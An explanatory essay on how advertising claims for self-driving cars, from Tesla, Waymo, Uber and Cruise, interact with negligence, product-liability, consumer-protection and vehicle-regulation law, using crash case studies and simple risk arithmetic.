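# Marketing claims and legal standards of care for self-driving cars

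## Automated cars, advertising claims and the law of careful driving

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Companies sell these cars, or rides in them, with promises of ease, speed and safety. Courts and regulators hold the cars to older rules, above all the rule that whoever drives must take reasonable care not to hurt anyone. The promises are often consistent with the rules, but they conflict when a paying passenger wants the car to squeeze into a small gap and a jury thinks, after a crash, that it should have waited.

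### Who is driving

The word "self-driving" covers two kinds of machine with very different legal consequences. The usual terms for telling them apart come from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. In its one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 feature either centres the car in its lane or matches its speed to the car ahead, and a Level 2 feature does both at once. At all three levels the human is driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals". At Level 3 the software does all the driving in stated conditions, such as a traffic jam, but may prompt the human to take over again. A Level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, never needs a human to take over. Level 5 would do the same everywhere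 and in all conditions.

Driver assistance here means Level 2, in which the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises at all times and remains the driver. An automated driving system (Level 3 and above) does the whole driving task in its stated conditions without human supervision.

The levels of driving automation depend on how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system, not on how well either performs them, so a very good Level 2 system is still Level 2. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, someone who stops watching the road while cruise control is on "still has the role of driver". Some Tesla owners now let the software handle 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026),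 but they are still responsible for the car on those trips.

Tesla's product is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. On its support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla tells owners that the car can drive "almost anywhere" under their supervision, changing lanes, making turns and negotiating roundabouts, but that FSD does not make the car autonomous or replace them as the driver. Tesla warns more bluntly in the owner's manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, that the car can "suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal", and lists construction zones, multi-lane turns and unprotected turns across fast traffic among the places where the driver may have to intervene.

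Waymo runs robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. An automated driving system controls these hired passenger cars, with no human driver. States differ on who legally counts as the driver. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* treats the engaged system as the driver or operator when officials assess compliance with traffic law. California's Vehicle Code, in the copy at LegalFix's *Section 38750*, defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. California police can also now cite the company that owns a driverless car for the car's traffic violations, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reported.

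None of this fully settles who pays after a crash. Arizona's rule covers traffic offences, and software has no money to pay damages. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes treating the software as a "computer driver" and judging its conduct as a court would judge a human driver's.

### Four kinds of law

Four bodies of law bear on how these cars drive and how companies sell them.

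| Kind of law | Who enforces it | When it acts | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured person, by suing whoever was careless | After harm | Money damages |
| Product liability | The injured person, by suing the maker or seller | After harm | Money damages |
| Consumer protection | Public agencies and prosecutors; in some places also buyers, competitors or consumer groups | Once a misleading claim is in circulation, crash or no crash | Orders to stop or correct the claim, penalties, refunds, loss of a sales licence |
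| Vehicle regulation | Approval bodies, licensing departments and safety agencies | Before a vehicle goes on the road, and again when a defect appears | Refusal or restriction of permission; recall |

To prove **negligence**, an injured person must establish a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. On the road the duty is rarely in doubt. Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of carefulness that the law requires. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), a model jury instruction, drivers must use reasonable care, keep a lookout, and "control the speed and movement of their vehicles". On its support page, Tesla similarly tells owners that they are responsible for "the speed and control" of the car at all times, whether FSD is on or off. Tesla thus leaves the owner with the same duty that a California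 jury would use to judge a driver.

To count as a cause, the carelessness must be "a substantial factor" in the harm, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024). A driver who was speeding a mile back, but was waiting at a red light when another car hit the bumper, breached the duty of care but did not cause the collision by speeding.

The best-known attempt at a formula for reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, which the torts textbook CALI's *Negligence* reproduces. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). If B is less than P × L, leaving out the precaution looks negligent. The law scholar Smith, in *Evolution of the Reasonable Automated Vehicle*, applied the same kind of arithmetic to a car approaching a pedestrian who might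 step out. If the loss of one life is valued at $10 million, slowing down is worth $100,000 when the chance of a fatal crash is 1%, and still worth $100 when it is 0.001%.

With these numbers, if a passenger's time is worth $30 an hour, five seconds of delay costs about four cents, and slowing down is justified whenever it removes a risk of death greater than about four in a billion. Hardly anyone drives like that, and Smith asked the audience, "Do you actually drive that cautiously?" Courts do not require it either. CALI's textbook treats Hand's formula as a guide to intuition, and juries still measure conduct against that of a reasonable person. But while a human driver never does this calculation, an engineer who sets the speed at which ten thousand cars pass a parked van could, and a lawyer may later ask whether anyone did.

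Traffic rules supply part of the standard. A court can adopt a statute as the measure of careful conduct, but the statute sets the civil standard only because the court accepts it, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*. A driver who obeys the statute can still be sued. In a 1931 case included in the Judicial Council's notes, the court held that a driver had to keep an ordinarily careful lookout for people in the street whether or not the car was within the speed limit. In a California appeal that Justia hosts, the trial judge had told the jury that local custom was relevant to ordinary care but did not necessarily control the answer. A driver can therefore point out that the rest of the traffic was doing 75, which is sometimes decent evidence but not a defence on its own.

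A **product liability** claim is made against the maker or seller of the car, rather than the person at the wheel, on the ground that a defect in the product caused the harm. The defect may be in how the maker built that particular car, in the design of every such car, or in the warnings. The injured person can sue for negligence, which under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* requires proof that the company was careless in, say, designing the product and that this was a substantial factor in the harm. They can also sue in strict liability, which requires a defect but no proof of carelessness. One way courts decide what counts as a defect is the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

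According to the law firm Severson's summary of an August 2018 California Supreme Court ruling, a manufacturer generally cannot defend a design by showing that its competitors do the same, because the whole industry may fall short of reasonable safety. Courts can still admit such evidence for narrower purposes, such as assessing the feasibility and cost of an alternative design.

An advertising claim can violate consumer-protection law even if no crash occurs. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general do much of the enforcing. Roughly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable buyer about something that matters to the purchase. A misleading headline can still be deceptive even if the small print qualifies it. The law allows puffery, which is vague sales praise, such as "the drive of your life", that courts do not treat as a factual claim.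 "Stops for every red light" is specific enough to count as a factual claim.

Plenty of real advertising comes close to that line. In July 2026 Tesla posted a video of a 93-year-old San Diego woman using FSD to visit her family, and it has told older drivers that the system "can give you back your freedom". But Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that the woman must still watch the road and be ready to take over. Brian White, an injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that people with slow reactions, failing sight or memory problems make "a poor backup for the software". Negligence law makes limited allowance for them. In California, drivers with mental disabilities owe the same ordinary care as everyone else. It is arguable whether the video misleads anyone, since the product's name includes "Supervised", a word Tesla added only after California regulators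 had accused it of misleading customers. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, Tesla went further in Europe, renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving after German objections to the old name.

**Vehicle regulation** can keep a car off the road before it hurts anyone. In European countries, a maker must obtain official permission, called type approval, for a type of vehicle or system before selling it for road use. American makers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) steps in later if a defect turns up. The first global technical regulation on automated driving systems is on the way, having received formal approval in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

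California also requires its own permits for Level 3 and above, first for testing with a human driver, then for testing without one, and finally for deployment. A company cannot avoid them just by describing its car as less automated, because the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) may use demonstrations, other agencies' reports and press coverage to decide whether the car has Level 3 features.

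The California DMV used these powers against Waymo in November 2026. On November 5, three of the company's robotaxis drove into a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On November 11, the DMV restricted Waymo's permit, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the DMV saw a pattern that earlier fixes had not corrected. Waymo had filed a recall over closed work zones in June.

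Two more recalls followed. A recall is a legally required remedy for a safety defect, and for driving software it usually means an update, with no visit to a garage. These two appear to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo is addressing the freeway problem for now by keeping its cars off freeways. It counted eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none involving a collision or injury. A negligence claim over those incidents would have failed because there was no damage, but regulators could act without waiting for any.

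### Three promises in one advertisement

Companies make three easily confused kinds of promise about automated cars. The first is about what the car can do. Tesla's "almost anywhere" is one example, and another is its October 2026 promise to bring unsupervised FSD to customers' cars the following year, which Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. The second is about how the car will drive. Tesla makes a mild promise of this kind when it says that FSD changes lanes "while maintaining your speed". The third is about how safe the car is. Tesla advertises "7x fewer major and minor collisions" with FSD engaged, and Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

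In a hypothetical case, an advertisement for a Level 2 system called Glide reads, "Glide takes you from your door to theirs. No dawdling: it sees the gap and goes. 80% fewer crashes. Driving, perfected." Small type underneath reads, "Driver must supervise at all times." A buyer switches Glide on and starts reading messages. On a wet freeway, the car pulls into a short gap. The driver behind brakes hard and hits the barrier, and a passenger breaks a leg.

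"From your door to theirs" is a promise about what the car can do. A regulator could have challenged it before the crash for suggesting that the car needs no supervision. After the crash, the injured passenger's lawyer would use it in a product-liability claim against the company, to show what an ordinary buyer would expect and why the company should have foreseen that a buyer might stop watching. The small type helps the company by shifting blame to the buyer, who was the driver throughout and was plainly negligent. A court may well find both the company and the buyer at fault.

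"80% fewer crashes" is a factual claim, and the company would need evidence for it. The claim also omits what the comparison is and which roads it covers. For a supervised system such as Tesla's, any such figure measures the software together with a human who is catching its mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how safe the software is alone. Even a sound statistic would not decide the passenger's case, because the jury would have to judge one merge on one wet afternoon. Similarly, Waymo's cars came off California's freeways despite the company's safety record.

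"Driving, perfected" is puffery, and nobody would spend long on it.

The remaining claim, "it sees the gap and goes", promises assertive driving, which means accepting smaller gaps, higher speeds or looser readings of traffic rules. A regulator might dismiss the phrase as too vague to mislead anyone, but it hints at the designers' aims, and a lawyer who read it would ask for the internal document that set the minimum gap. Such documents can be damaging. According to CALI's textbook, when a company breaks its own protocols, the injured side can use them to argue that even the defendant thought the conduct wrong. Here the company may have followed its protocol, and the car did what the advertisement promised. A consumer-protection agency would have little to object to in a true claim, but its truth is no defence to negligence, because keeping the promise may be what breached the duty of care.

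Human drivers never have to write down the smallest gap in traffic they will take, but software needs a value for it, or at least training that has the same effect, and every car in the fleet then drives accordingly. The company's customers may want that value low, while a jury would want it higher. A jury's view can also change. Smith argued that law, engineering and the marketplace all reflect and help to shape what people think is reasonable, so a city full of brisk robotaxis might in time make brisk driving look ordinary. Until then, the car can have only one setting, so which should determine it when the advertised promise and the required standard of care differ?

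## Why commercial pressure might make automated cars less careful

A company deciding how cautiously its cars should drive gets feedback from passengers every day but almost never from juries. Passengers notice when the car waits at a junction while other traffic gets through, or brakes hard for no reason, but they hardly ever see a crash. Average human drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, according to Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*. At that rate, someone who rode 10,000 miles a year would encounter a fatal crash about once every 10,000 years on average. Lesser crashes are much more common, but still rare compared with slow left turns. If the company tunes its cars in response to ratings, complaints and repeat bookings, nearly all of that feedback will be about comfort and speed.

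Competition adds to the pressure. Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor and the main author of a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, told a congressional hearing in July 2023 that companies had a huge incentive to cut corners and "bet on getting lucky" until the next milestone or round of funding. Companies that need funding within months can easily discount the risk of a crash years later.

Part of the harm also falls on people outside the car. The passenger enjoys the time saved, while a cyclist or an oncoming driver bears some of the risk and gets nothing for it. Negligence law is supposed to send that cost back to the company, but some injured people never sue, others settle for less than they lost, and others cannot prove what the software did. Koopman adds that companies can force claims into private arbitration on favourable terms, which lowers the expected cost of each injury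 and keeps defects out of public view. (An arbitration clause normally binds only people who agreed to it, so this matters more for passengers than for pedestrians.)

Commercial pressure can make a car less careful even if nobody at the company wants a dangerous one. Comfort and safety usually go together, since a driver who looks well ahead is both smooth and safe, but they conflict when the software is unsure what it is looking at. Engineers must decide how strong the evidence of an obstacle has to be before the car brakes. If they set the threshold low, the car stops for shadows, but if they set it high, it will sometimes fail to stop for a person. Better sensors and software can reduce both errors, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. Passengers complain only about the unnecessary stops, which puts pressure on the company to raise the threshold.

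### A left turn across traffic

A left turn across oncoming traffic puts rough numbers on the argument. All the inputs here are assumptions, picked for easy arithmetic.

Suppose that oncoming cars arrive at random, at an average rate of q per second, and that a robotaxi turns at the first gap of at least g seconds. The chance that any one gap is long enough is e^(−qg), so the robotaxi lets an average of e^(qg) − 1 gaps go by before it finds one. Multiplying that number by the average length of the gaps it refuses gives the mean wait in seconds:

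(e^(qg) − qg − 1) / q

At q = 0.2, or one oncoming car every five seconds on average, a robotaxi that requires an eight-second gap waits about 11.8 seconds, while one that accepts a six-second gap waits about 5.6. Accepting the shorter gap saves more than six seconds because 30% of gaps last at least six seconds and only 20% last at least eight. The saving grows with traffic, reaching almost 15 seconds at q = 0.3, so the temptation to accept shorter gaps is greatest on the busiest roads.

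The effect on safety is harder to know. If the turn takes four seconds, the shorter gap cuts the margin from four seconds to two. That is enough unless an oncoming driver is speeding or the robotaxi pauses halfway across.

Learned Hand's formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent, offers one way to judge this trade-off. Here the precaution is waiting for the longer gap, and the burden is 6.2 seconds of delay. If time is worth one cent a second ($36 an hour), the delay costs 6.2 cents. If a crash costs $1 million, the expected harm exceeds 6.2 cents, and the shorter gap fails Hand's test, when it adds more than about one crash per 16 million turns.

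The company's own calculation may give a different result. Suppose it collects the whole value of the quicker trip, through fares and repeat business, but pays only a third of the cost of a crash. It then profits from the shorter gap until the added risk reaches one crash per 5.4 million turns. If the added risk is between the threshold under Hand's formula and this higher one, the shorter gap is negligent but still profitable for the company.

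A company that paid for all the harm would have the same break-even point as the rest of society, so a lot depends on the assumption that it pays only a third. That share probably varies by product. When a Level 2 car crashes, the human supervisor takes much of the blame, whereas a robotaxi company has no human driver to share it with. Both kinds of company have had to decide how boldly their cars drive. Waymo chose to make its robotaxis more assertive, and Tesla has speeding settings in the United States and Europe.

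### Uber's crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's data from the trip. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

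| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
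| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel |

The car lost a little speed before the alert because it was slowing for a right turn on its planned route, not because of Herzberg.

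Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. That is hard to excuse, because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company's operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on the job.

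Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over but received no alert. If the car could then avoid the collision within those limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, and would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, in which the car would manoeuvre violently to avoid a hazard that did not exist.

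The second of those limits was on jerk, which passengers feel as a lurch. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that this limit mattered more than the delay. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as its limits allowed, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the jerk limit Uber adopted after the crash, which was four times as high, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

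Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, and accounts of the crash often conflate this with the one-second delay. The final report gives technical reasons for disabling it. Volvo and Uber both told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Fortune (2018) had reported an earlier, preliminary finding in May 2018 that Uber switched off Volvo's system to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", which sounds like a decision about ride comfort. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, assuming perfect sensors. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency, settled which system took priority, and left Volvo's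 braking on. The technical conflicts were real, but Uber could have resolved them earlier.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's light oversight contributed. The NTSB also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit had over 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. It had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. In the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018, they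 caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone policy.

These findings would be powerful evidence in a negligence case, but federal law bars litigants from using an NTSB accident report in a damages suit over the same accident. In any case, Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter about a year or more before the final report came out.

### How much the smooth ride mattered

The evidence on whether Uber held back the brakes for a smoother ride comes mostly from journalists. In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation based on interviews with seven current and former employees and on internal emails. According to the employees, leaders of the self-driving unit feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would shut it down. They planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the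 year.

In November 2017, a member of the product team circulated a document that asked engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics" and allowed one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end event. Two days later, several engineers emailed to say they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could itself cause a crash if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

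Matousek and Bort's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Business Insider's shorter version of the story, reported that a desire to impress Khosrowshahi was part of the motive. The emails do not support a claim that strong. The timing is suggestive, but the engineers' stated reason fits what Uber later told the NTSB about false alarms, and the NTSB does not list ride comfort among Uber's reasons. One employee noted that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, but that describes an effect of the decision, not its purpose. Khosrowshahi told staff that the investigation was not "a true reflection" of the unit, but according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, he also said that "we did screw up".

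The pressure for a smooth ride is therefore fairly well documented, but its influence on the braking decision is not. Uber's staffing of its test cars is a better example of commercial pressure. The engineers' reasoning depended on the operator paying attention, and that autumn Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it put more test vehicles on the road. It also let the company log twice as many miles with the same pair of operators, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*. Uber argued that a new tablet had made the second operator's note-taking simple enough for one person. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made the task simpler, but found that the remaining operator still had more to do, had to look away from the road to do it, and no longer had a colleague as a check.

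The industry treated miles driven as a measure of progress. Uber later conceded in its safety report that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives", since an operator who wants to record long stretches of uninterrupted automated driving may be slow to take the wheel. Employees also described large bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had since ended them. Some staff objected before the crash. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that a manager warned executives about safety only days before it.

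A commentary on the investigation, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, mainly blames poor supervision by safety drivers and treats the software as secondary, because every prototype makes dangerous mistakes. That seems right, and it is close to the NTSB's view. But commercial pressure could still have contributed, because Uber had been economising on supervision.

The Tempe crash is only a partial test of whether commercial pressure makes automated cars less careful. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so there were no customers to complain about the braking, and it was executives who had to be impressed. The crash supports the claim that a race to show progress can weaken safety precautions, but it is little evidence of what happens when a mature robotaxi service starts competing for fares.

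### Reasons for a company to be careful

A serious crash can cost a company much more than the damages it pays the victim. Its insurer may raise the premium, the state may suspend its permit, and customers may stop booking. A bad mistake by one robotaxi also brings every car with the same software under suspicion, whereas a human driver's mistake does not take other drivers off the road.

That could reverse the result of the left-turn example. If the company expects a crash to cost it $5 million, including lost business and permits, the shorter gap is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than one crash per 81 million turns. The company would then be five times as cautious as Hand's formula requires.

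An automated car might even be too cautious, because hesitation is dangerous as well. A car that stops without an obvious reason risks being hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, excluding the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed needless braking, and human drivers also get rear-ended at red lights, so the figure is only suggestive. Koopman, a critic of hasty deployment, complained that robotaxis were stopping where they blocked emergency vehicles. Making an overly cautious car more assertive may therefore make it safer, so a company that does this cannot be presumed to be sacrificing safety for speed.

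The Tempe crash certainly set back Uber's testing program. The company stopped all testing on public roads the next day. Arizona's governor ordered its testing there suspended a week later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. When it resumed testing in December, it put two operators in each car and kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had also dropped action suppression, and it told the NTSB that this had not increased false alarms, at least at that speed. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

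All of this happened after Herzberg's death. The prospect of such losses should have made Uber careful beforehand, but it may not have, for two reasons. First, Arizona had never required Uber to apply for permission to test, so the state had no permit it could threaten to revoke. Second, the threat of ruin is a weaker deterrent for people who already expect to fail. If the unit's leaders believed they would lose the project unless they showed quick progress, a crash that closed it would have left them little worse off than caution would. Koopman's remark about betting on luck applies most strongly to companies in that position, because a rich company with an established service has much more to lose.

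### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, had rich owners, paying passengers and California permits, so it is a better test of whether the threat of losses makes a company careful. In July 2023 it ran full-page advertisements in the *New York Times* and several local papers under the headline "Humans are terrible drivers" (Dnistran, 2023, *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism From Former NHTSA*). Cruise claimed in the advertisement that its own cars never drove distracted, drowsy or drunk.

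In August 2023, California's utilities commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco (Fortune, 2023). Later that month, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, sending a passenger to hospital. Cruise agreed to immediately take half its robotaxis off the city's streets (Hetzner, 2023, *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's*).

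On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran her over, which Cruise later called unavoidable. The software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, for which it was set to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. As the car moved forward, it dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet.

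This failure does not seem to reflect passenger impatience. Pulling over after a minor collision is reasonable, since a robotaxi that stops in its lane blocks traffic, which cities were already complaining about. The failure does show how little the advertisement had promised. The car was not distracted, drowsy or drunk, but it still did something that few human drivers would do after running someone over.

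Cruise's failure to tell officials about the dragging turned a bad crash into a crisis. By the following morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it. That day, staff met officials from NHTSA, the California DMV and the San Francisco mayor's office, and played, or tried to play, a video that showed it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The company's written report to NHTSA that afternoon left out the dragging, and so did another report ten days after the crash.

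Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out why. After interviewing 88 employees and contractors, the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and a "myopic focus" on correcting news stories that held the Cruise car responsible for a crash that a human driver had started. Quinn Emanuel did not connect this focus to the summer's advertising, but a connection is plausible. Cruise had just told the country that humans were terrible drivers, and it badly wanted people to know that a human was at fault here, which was true but incomplete.

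Ten months later, in November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. It does not flatly contradict the law firm's finding on intent, since that finding mainly concerned the meetings and the charge concerned the written report. But Cruise had commissioned the law firm's more favorable account, while the admission was against the company's own interest.

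Cruise's fines were small compared with its losses. It paid a criminal fine of $500,000, and NHTSA separately fined it $1.5 million for failing to report details of the crash, as KSFO reported. Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. That is about $3 million a day, more than the two fines combined. Fines that small give a company of that size little reason to change its driving software.

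Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. On October 24, 2023, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Within days, Cruise had grounded its driverless cars across the country. GM then replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 staff, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market" (ABC News, *GM scraps Cruise's robotaxi service*, 2024). The crash was not the only cause, since a business losing so much money might have closed anyway, but the grounding must have helped Cruise's competitors.

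A regulator that controls permits can frighten a large company, but it is less clear what Cruise's competitors should have learned from its suspension. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main grounds, that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which implies that a more candid company might have kept its permits. If so, the lesson for competitors was to tell regulators everything after a bad crash. They should certainly do that, but it has little bearing on how carefully their cars should drive, such as how large a gap to wait for before turning left.

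Regulators would also find a badly chosen gap much harder to spot. Suppose that a fleet of 4,500 robotaxis, about the size of Waymo's, makes 20 such turns per car each day, and that the shorter gap adds one crash per 10 million turns. On the earlier assumptions, accepting that rate would be both negligent and profitable. The fleet would have one extra crash about every four months. Each would look like an ordinary collision at a junction, quite possibly with a speeding human driver to blame, and investigators would need the company's own records to connect it to the setting.

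## Waymo's decision to make its robotaxis more assertive

Waymo has publicly said that it made its cars drive more assertively, a kind of change that companies seldom announce. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick called this "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic on busy streets.

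Robotaxis had been disruptive. One regular Waymo passenger told Bindley about waiting several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) described a video of six Cruise robotaxis that had stood at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes. Waymo, meanwhile, was responding to letters protesting its own plans to expand.

The change had begun by the spring of 2025. In June, SFist (2025) reported that Waymo's engineers had been testing more humanlike driving habits so that passengers would arrive slightly sooner. David Margines, another product director, argued that these habits also made the cars safer, because other road users can better predict a car that drives as they expect. Margines said Waymo's data supported this, but SFist had not seen the data.

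Waymo's executives therefore confirm that the commercial pressure described earlier affected how the cars drive, but they deny that it made the cars less careful.

### What people saw

Waymo's cars used to be known for politeness. They let other drivers go first at four-way stops and reliably made room for anyone who needed to merge. By late 2025, people in San Francisco were describing less polite driving to Bindley. One driver had followed two Waymos that changed lanes together in a tunnel where the driver had never seen anyone do so. Another Waymo moved off from a four-way stop alongside the next car instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes seconds later without signalling. The passenger who had been stuck behind the furniture now rated Waymo's cars as highly as Uber drivers, though the Waymos sometimes passed uncomfortably close to other vehicles.

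These anecdotes vary in quality. One person had only heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop sign, and Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. A reporter looking for a change in the cars' behaviour will also tend to find people who noticed one.

Waymo has confirmed the general change but not any particular violation, and Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, blamed the new programming for illegal U-turns and for a Waymo that drove through a red light into a police standoff. The new programming may have caused these violations, but software can also run a red light because it has misinterpreted the scene, and cautiously programmed software makes that kind of mistake too.

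### Passing a stopped truck

As an example of a sensible trade-off, Ludwick described a delivery truck stopped in the lane on a street with a double yellow line. Drivers should not cross the line, but they should not obstruct traffic either. A human would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

The two rules conflict less than Ludwick suggested. California's Vehicle Code forbids driving to the left of a double yellow line, with exceptions mainly for turns and none for passing a stopped truck. But the code's rule against blocking traffic has an exception for stops that safety or the law requires. A car that waits behind the truck because of the line is arguably obeying both rules.

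Few drivers would wait all afternoon behind a stopped truck, though. In California, breaking a traffic statute creates a presumption of negligence, which a driver can rebut by showing that a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done the same. A jury would probably accept that defense from someone who passed a truck that was plainly there for a long delivery, but it might not if the truck had stopped only ten seconds earlier to let someone out.

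A careful human driver first checks that the truck is parked and not waiting in a queue. The driver then edges out far enough to see, waits for a long gap in the oncoming traffic, and passes slowly in case someone steps out from in front of the truck. If the manoeuvre takes 100 feet at 15 mph, the car is in the wrong lane for about four and a half seconds. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers 200 feet in that time, so the driver needs at least 300 feet of clear road, and preferably more.

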